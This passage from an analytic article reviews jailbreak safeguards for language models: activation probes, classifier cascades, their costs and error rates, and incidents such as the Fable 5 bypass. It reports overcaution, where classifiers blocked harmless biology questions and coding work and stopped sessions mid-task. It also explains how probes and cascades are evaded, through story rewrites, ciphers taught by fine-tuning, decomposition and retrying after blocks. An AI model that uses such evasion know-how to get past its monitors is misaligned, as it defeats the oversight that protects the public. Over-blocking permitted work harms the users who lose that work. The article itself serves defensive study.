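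Their main difficulty was length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several complete software projects, and a harmful request can sit anywhere among them. The simplest probe averages its scores over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) · Σ w · x_j

where x_j holds the activations at token j. If a prompt has 900,000 tokens and the harmful request takes up 100 of them, the request supplies one nine-thousandth of the average. A probe of this kind missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

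Taking a maximum instead of an average avoids the dilution. The design that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax passes the activations through a small neural network, which turns x_j into y_j, and then computes several scores per token. It keeps the highest value of each score and adds these up:

f = Σ max_j (v_h · y_j), summed over the scores h

A long harmless text can't lower this number but can raise it, because every extra token is another chance of a misleadingly high score. The researchers therefore chose a compromise similar to Anthropic's averaging. They compute a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and take the highest.

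The table shows part of the results. The last two rows show general-purpose models given a written instruction to judge each request. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Check | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall error |
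|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 2.2% |

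Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better than the new designs, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. When Google had an AI system search about 2,500 designs, the system also arrived at probes that take a maximum.

In the paper's table, Flash and Pro made slightly fewer errors overall than the best probe, although the text says at one point that this probe beat all the prompted models. The error bars are wide, so the safest conclusion is that the best probes performed nearly as well as these models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes for cyber misuse with Gemini.

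The rewritten attacks were the biggest problem. A language model had turned each harmful request into part of a story, and a grader had checked that the answers were still harmful. The chosen probe missed 42% of these attacks, twice as many as Flash. A more elaborate attack that adjusted its wording after each failure did little better than the single rewrite. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker responds to the defence. Stories differ from ciphers, though, because they surround the request with other material that the model also has to represent, while a cipher leaves the underlying request unchanged.

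### Do probes recognise requests in a cipher they have not seen?

He and colleagues tested the mechanism directly. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1's activations for plain text, then tested it on texts in five ciphers that the model could not read. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one, was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained the model to read the ciphers and applied the same probe unchanged. Its AUROC rose to as much as 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text.

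Both tests used the same texts and the same probe, and only the model had changed. If the probe had reacted only to the odd look of enciphered text, it should have done about equally well both times. The difference in its performance is good evidence that it uses what the model has decoded, at least for small models and ciphers that replace or rearrange characters.

Youstra and colleagues (2025) studied a related attack in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own data, and an attacker can use this to teach the model a cipher and then harmful answers in that cipher. The training data looks harmless, so filters on it may miss the attack. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on several ciphers and on ordinary tasks, then fitted a single probe to the activations of many versions. The table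 shows the share of harmful requests that each check caught in ciphers the probe was not trained on.

| Cipher | Probe | Separate Claude model | The retrained model checking itself | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter substitution with a new key | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Words hidden in lines of verse | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 0.2% |
| Letters replaced by grid positions | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |

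The Claude model and the self-check had instructions to flag encrypted messages, so they could succeed without decoding anything. They did worse on the verse, which doesn't look encrypted. The probe did well on all three and made almost no mistakes on harmless requests in plain text.

But every enciphered request in the test was harmful, so a probe that had learned to flag any enciphered text would have scored just as well. The "new" ciphers were also fairly similar to those in the training data, which included other letter substitutions and another way of hiding words in verse. These results show that a probe can recognise an unfamiliar cipher attack, but not that it recognises the harm in the message.

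The two studies also seem to disagree about training. Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers and improved sharply after they added one family of ciphers to its training data, while the probe from He and colleagues worked without them. The results may differ partly because Youstra and colleagues counted verdicts at a fixed threshold, while He and colleagues reported AUROC, which depends only on how the texts rank. A cipher that lowered every score by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged and still push most attacks below the threshold. Youstra and colleagues' probe also read only a single token, which gave it fewer chances to find the decoded meaning than a probe that reads a whole exchange.

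The OMNIGUARD classifier, which also reads activations, did less well on ciphers and program code. But its builders tested different encodings without first teaching the model to read them, so some of the failures may have occurred because the model could not decode the requests.

### Do probes work across languages?

Translation is a milder disguise than a cipher, and large models have learned many languages in pretraining. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for a shared internal signal in 14 of them. For each language, they subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones:

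r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The resulting directions were roughly parallel across the languages. Removing the English direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing in the other languages too, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had the same effect. So the direction a probe uses in one language has a good chance of being right for another. However, harmful and harmless prompts often lay close together in languages other than English, which makes it hard to set a threshold between them.

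Nearly all of these languages have plenty of text online. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added tests of Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The refusal direction from Belarusian worked in most of the other languages, much like the English one. The directions from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own.

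A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so a direction for refusal is not quite the same as a direction for harm. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes for harm on English prompts and applied them to nine other languages. One test used ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, and the other used harmless prompts worded like the harmful ones. The table gives the AUROC with Qwen2.5-7B for some of the languages. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

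| Language | Harmless prompts are ordinary | Harmless prompts sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On the harder test, the probe could barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Amharic, although it appeared to work in every language on the easy test. Poor translation doesn't fully explain this, because the probe's performance fell ten times as much in Telugu as in Vietnamese, even though the translations were about equally good. A second model showed the same pattern.

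This casts doubt on the idea that a probe can read any request the model can answer. A model may understand an Amharic request well enough to attempt an answer, while its activations hardly distinguish a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. The answer may be poor, but partial understanding seems to be enough for the model to comply, even when it is too little for a probe to work reliably. The same could be true of a cipher that a model has only half mastered.

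*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that models do represent harm in these languages but fail to act on it, so a few examples can correct a classifier. With Gemma, examples from one such language helped almost as much in other languages (F1 of 0.908) as in that language itself (0.912). With Llama, the benefit carried over less well (0.628 against 0.804). Balani and Panda reply that a new threshold can get useful results from a weak signal, so a recovery doesn't prove that the signal was strong. Either way, the practical advice for a company that wants to protect users in Swahili is to collect some Swahili examples, including harmless ones that sound dangerous.

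### When probes learn the wrong pattern

Even in English, a probe can do well in a test without having learned to recognise harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on common datasets of harmful and harmless requests. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. A probe for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on one set of harmful requests.

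An accuracy of 0.5% is far worse than guessing, so the probe had learned a pattern that usually gave the wrong answer. One possible cause is that the harmful training examples were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions. To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the dangerous part of each harmful request with something innocent, such as bread, and kept the rest of the sentence. Most probes still flagged most of these requests. When the researchers also rephrased the sentences, the probes correctly passed between 83% and 100% of them, so they had evidently relied on how the requests were phrased.

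The probes also reacted to single words, flagging between 40% and 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A simple program that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, which suggests that the original tests were too easy for a method that looks beyond wording to score much higher.

These probes had narrow training data, often a single harmful collection and a single harmless one. Anthropic's training data contains many rewritten versions of each request and harmless texts on the same subjects, which makes such shortcuts less useful. Balani and Panda's English results also suggest that training data matters, since a probe trained on similar-sounding prompts could separate them almost perfectly. So the failures in *False Sense of Security* show problems with training data and tests more than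 a limit on what a probe can do.

Later work has made probes somewhat better at handling unfamiliar attacks. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used three models and 13 collections, always testing on a collection left out of training. They added a short instruction after the user's request telling the model to classify the input, read the probe at the end of that instruction, and then discarded the instruction so that the user's answer stayed the same. This improved the average AUROC by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to sort inputs into meaningless classes A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin claim only that being asked to classify makes the model's activations easier to separate, not that their probe reads harm itself.

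### How hard is a probe to fool?

Anthropic describes internal probes as "harder to fool" than other checks because a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. It also compares the probe's readings to "gut intuitions", which overstates the sophistication of a weighted sum. The claim that probes are harder to fool has some support. Attackers can't see a commercial model's activations and can change them only by changing the text. If they change the text so much that the model no longer represents the request, the model won't answer the request either.

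An attacker only has to bring the probe's weighted sum below a threshold while the model still understands the request, and the stories in Google's test often did that. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) notes that activations can be manipulated so that a probe no longer detects unsafe content. Youstra and colleagues found about 100 independent directions that each separated their harmful and harmless requests perfectly. Hiding harm from every possible probe would therefore be difficult, but a deployed probe usually reads only one direction, and they warn that it may miss harm that shows up along the others.

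The favourable experiments leave open whether probes cope with a person who is trying to beat them. Anthropic's 7,000 attacks were fixed in advance, Youstra and colleagues tried no adaptive attacks, and He and colleagues list attackers who know about the probe as a gap in their study. For now, there is much better evidence that probes cope with a new cipher.

### Access and retraining

A probe needs the guarded model's activations, so a business that buys online access to a commercial model normally can't run its own. The business receives only text and has to rely on the provider's probe or use a separate filter.

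A new model usually needs a new probe, but training one takes little compute compared with training a full classifier. The developer runs the labelled exchanges through the new model, records the activations and fits one set of weights.

A probe trained on one model may also work on its close relatives. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a reasoning model and a chat model. The probes ranked requests about as well as before, although the direction for harm had turned by up to 35 degrees. Even at 35 degrees, the old and new directions are similar, with a cosine of about 0.82. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost at right angles, with a cosine near zero.

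The thresholds held up less well. A threshold set on one collection of prompts did not suit another, and on a separate set the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A company that reuses an old probe on a new model would still have to set the threshold again and measure false alarms on its own traffic.

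## Combining the checks: cascades, computing cost and false alarms

A probe takes almost no computing to run, but it flags too many harmless scientific questions. A good exchange classifier makes fewer of these mistakes, but running one on every conversation takes a lot of computing. Developers can get much of the benefit of both with a cascade. The first check uses little computing and reads all the traffic, while the second uses more and reads only the exchanges that the first one flags. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because it only passes cases on. Anthropic compares this to sending a difficult case up to a manager.

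### What a cascade costs

Suppose the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the costly check costs c₂, and the cheap check escalates (passes on) a share q of the traffic. The average cost per exchange is then

C = c₁ + q · c₂

Cunningham and colleagues built their first cascade from two exchange classifiers. They fine-tuned the costly one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and put an internal model about a third as costly in front of it. The small model escalated about 10% of traffic. If the larger model costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs

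C = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

This is less than half the cost of running the larger model on everything. The small model accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of the total, so escalating 5% instead of 10% would save little and bring the cost down only to 0.38. A much cheaper first check saves far more. With a probe, c₁ is close to zero, and with 5.5% of traffic escalated the cost is

C ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

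which is about an eighth of 0.43.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the first cascade needed 5.4 times less computing than their earlier exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from a newer model and more efficient software, not from the cascade. With those changes, the Haiku 4.5 classifier already needed about a third as much computing as its predecessor.

The compute saved also depends on who uses the service. A company whose customers are mostly chemists might have to escalate 40% of exchanges, and the probe cascade's compute use would then be 0.40, about seven times as much as on ordinary traffic.

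### Attacks and false alarms in a cascade

In the simplest cascade, the service refuses an exchange only if both checks flag it. If the cheap check flags a share a₁ of attacks, and the costly check flags a share a₂ of the attacks it receives, the cascade catches

a₁ · a₂

of all attacks. With 99% and 95%, that is 94%. False alarms multiply in the same way, which helps the user. If the cheap check escalates 5% of harmless exchanges and the costly check wrongly flags 1% of those, the service refuses only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. By contrast, when two filters can each block by themselves, their false alarms add up.

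Encoded requests can defeat a cascade at its first check, because a small model can usually read fewer encodings than a large one, and an attack that the first check misses never reaches the better one. Cunningham and colleagues set the small model's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections. This is evidence that it would catch similar attacks, but not that it would catch a new cipher. A probe may work better as the first check because it can use the guarded model's own decoding of the request, but Cunningham and colleagues did not measure this advantage.

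### Anthropic's production system

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues put a probe in front. It scores every exchange while the model writes. When the score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the service combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose a student asks how vaccines work. The probe gives a score of 2 (an 88% probability that the exchange is harmful), and the classifier gives −4 (2%). The combined score is −0.7, or 33%, so with a threshold of 50% the service lets the answer continue. Suppose instead that a disguised attack scores −1 with the classifier (27%) but 3 with the probe (95%). The combined score is 1.2, or 77%, so the service stops an answer that the classifier alone would have let through.

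Combining a probe's score with a classifier's helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks that Cunningham and colleagues used to test the probe, this pair stopped more attacks than a pair of ordinary classifiers, which takes more computing power to run. They chose the best weights for combining the scores on the same attacks they used for the comparison. This inflates the result, but probably only slightly, since equal weights did almost as well.

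On those recordings, such a cascade let fewer attacks through than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computing. On real traffic, the production system escalated 5.5% of exchanges, so it needed about an eighteenth of the computing.

The figures for real traffic come from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored live conversations without acting on the scores. It would have refused 0.05% of them. Out of a million exchanges, it would escalate 55,000 and refuse 500, so over 99% of the escalated exchanges would go ahead. The false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%, because some of the 500 may be real attacks.

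Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that takes less computing to run, because the Haiku-based classifier uses the same amount whichever model it guards.

Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than that of its original classifiers. This figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the increase of 0.38 percentage points reported in the first paper, which was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for a system of the older type on production traffic. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third.

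### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in their contest for paid attackers. As before, a serious vulnerability is a strategy that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Computing cost | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries, with 95% interval | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
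| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) | 0.050% |

The intervals follow from the counts if attackers find vulnerabilities at random and at a steady rate per query. The number found then has a Poisson distribution,

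P(k) = λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!

where k is the number found and λ is the number to expect on average. Finding 13 vulnerabilities is compatible with any λ from 6.9 to 22.2, and finding one is compatible with any λ from 0.03 to 5.6. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the ranges in the table.

All four ranges overlap, and chance could explain the difference between any two systems. The production system had the lowest rate, but its range extends above the older system's best estimate of 1.9, so the results don't rule out that it is easier to break than the older system. If it were only as robust as the cascade of two classifiers, attackers would still have found at most one vulnerability about half the time.

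The result is somewhat clearer when the systems are grouped. The three that read the request and the answer together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. That is moderate evidence for reading the request and answer together, but it can't show which of the three newer systems is best. The real uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest, because one person may send thousands of related queries, and because the guarded models and some of the contest's questions and rewards changed between tests.

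The differences in computation don't depend on luck in a contest. The table therefore best supports the narrower claim that Anthropic cut the computation to about a thirtieth of the older system's, with no sign that the checks became easier to break.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the production system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of any system. But the minimum tends to fall as more vulnerabilities are found, so the comparison favours the system with only one. The five vulnerabilities in the cascade of two classifiers took an average of 33 hours to find.

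No single jailbreak from the bounty programme got detailed answers to all the questions past the cascade of two classifiers. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The counts in the table therefore show what paid participants found under contest conditions, and better-equipped attackers can find more.

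### Google's cascade for Gemini

The cascade built by Kramár and colleagues uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. It treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, and as an attack if the score is at or above τ₂. It sends the request to a large Gemini model with written instructions only if the score falls in between. In Anthropic's production system, a high probe score leads to a further check, whereas Google's design relies on the probe alone for both high and low scores.

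When the probe deferred about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either Flash or the probe alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can do better than Flash at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The cost formula implies that sending 8% of requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if the deferred requests were of average length. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different settings, or the deferred requests were shorter than average.

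The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade roughly matches Flash with a small fraction of the compute than that it outperforms Flash. Like the probes, the cascade is also vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

Beyond a certain point, deferring more requests to the large model increased the error, because the probe had been right about many of the cases that the large model got wrong. Flash also made a better second check than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending. Developers who build a cascade therefore can't assume that a more expensive check is more accurate.

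### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of caution

The systems above mostly targeted a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that covered much broader subjects. They checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic gave a more lightly guarded version of the same model, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of partners.

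When a classifier flagged a request, the service passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. A false alarm does less harm this way, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of none, so the company can set a lower threshold. Anthropic set its thresholds cautiously and chose to divert most requests about biology and chemistry. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a diversion. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because one session can contain many requests.

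Before the launch, a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

#### The bypass in June

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards.

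Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the weakness in general terms. With the technique, the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration.

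Anthropic concluded that the bypass was minor. It had set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a "safety margin". In its view, the Amazon technique got requests in this margin past the classifiers, but not dangerous ones.

Anthropic was judging its own product at a time when it wanted the controls lifted. Still, the comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these particular answers gave an attacker little that was new, though it is weaker evidence about what the same technique might have obtained on harder tasks. It is also unclear from the description whether the requests were encoded or just worded in a way that the classifiers did not recognise, so we can learn little from the case about unfamiliar encodings.

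The dispute showed that companies and governments had no common way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, while a universal jailbreak could score high on all four.

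#### The return in July

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that government testers described the safeguards as "extraordinarily strong", though this assessment, like the 99% figure, reached the public through Anthropic.

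A 99% block rate may not be enough against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice the account. But the 99% figure covers only one known technique.

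The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The fix inconvenienced programmers, although according to Anthropic the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

#### The correction in August

Users complained about false alarms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. The blocked biology requests had become a running joke, and one observer complained that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

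In August Anthropic cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had blocked almost all biology at launch because a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Sharma and colleagues had used the same method to reduce false alarms on chemistry, but before launch rather than after.

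Everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an older model (now Opus 5), so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers separate access.

Anthropic says that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't report how many attacks were missed before and after the change. The 85% figure therefore measures how much the burden on harmless users fell, but not whether more attacks now get through. Raising the threshold on the same classifier can't reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, but a better classifier can. Because Anthropic retrained the classifier, much of the improvement probably came from better classification rather than a higher threshold.

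### OpenAI's layered monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that uses a different kind of low-compute check. A fast classifier scans every conversation and checks only whether it concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the subjects OpenAI guards most closely. If it does, a specially trained reasoning model identifies which category of risk the answer falls into, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

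Recognising a subject is easier than recognising harm, since the low-compute check doesn't have to tell a virologist from an attacker. But it also escalates harmless conversations about biology, which increases the computing needed on a service that many biologists use. An encoding can also hide the subject of a request as easily as the harm in it. OpenAI now bases some of these classifiers on the model's activations, and escalates a conversation if any of them flags it. Using activations should help with encodings that the guarded model can read.

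For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers while the model writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes the answer or stops it for good. Only suspicious answers are paused, so most users see no delay.

The table compares the three designs.

| | Anthropic (Sonnet 4.5) | Google (tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) |
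|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | Probe for help with weapons | Probe for help with cyber-attacks | Classifiers that recognise the subject, some of them using activations |
| Costly check | Classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose Gemini model with instructions | Specially trained reasoning model |
| Text covered | Request and answer | Request only | Request and answer |
| What decides a suspicious case | Weighted mix of both scores | The costly check alone | The costly check alone |

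OpenAI's description of its design gives no escalation rate or computing cost, so its system can't be compared with the other two by the cost formula. The card does include an outside test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. In that test, the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The test counts both the model's own refusals and the monitors' blocks, so it can't show which of them caused the change.

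Decomposition attacks remain a problem for all three designs because each request may be permissible on its own. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts. When an account's activity crosses a risk threshold, the company may review it more closely, apply stricter refusals or ban the user. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks that run across many requests.

### The effort needed to break layered checks

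OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find. One part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, not counting the computing used by the models that carried out the attacks. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Both results come from OpenAI's own summary.

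Government testers provide a more independent measure. The UK AI Security Institute found the roughly fortyfold rise in expert time between two models for certain kinds of harmful request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), written by the head of the institute's team of attackers, reports that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. This fits developers' priorities, since biological weapons were among the first subjects to get dedicated classifiers.

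Davies also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so developers can't rely on a more capable model to be better protected and have to build the protection separately.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the institute's skilled team still needed only about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The Anthropic system's one vulnerability took 30 hours, but the attackers, subjects and standards of success all differed, so the fivefold difference in time doesn't measure a difference in robustness.

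The hours also measure only the time it takes to find a jailbreak. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, each further question takes little effort until the company blocks it. A narrow jailbreak is less useful for a long task. OpenAI argues in its system card for GPT-5.6 that serious cyber-attacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak.

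Whether it does depends on what happens after a block. Suppose an attack needs n exchanges and each gets past the checks with probability p. If a single block ends the whole attempt, the attacker needs on average

1/pⁿ

attempts. With p at 90% and n at 50, that is about 194 attempts of up to 50 exchanges each. If the attacker can go back and retry only the blocked exchange, the average is n/p, or about 56 exchanges in total. The first number grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the second grows only in proportion to it.

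Real attackers may be able to go back and try again after a block. In one of its tests of Fable 5, Anthropic let an automated attacker restart or rewind the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. If a service doesn't keep track of blocked attempts, the attacker needs only the smaller effort of these two calculations, however accurate the classifiers are. Restricting an account after repeated blocks makes retries harder, at least until the attacker opens another account.
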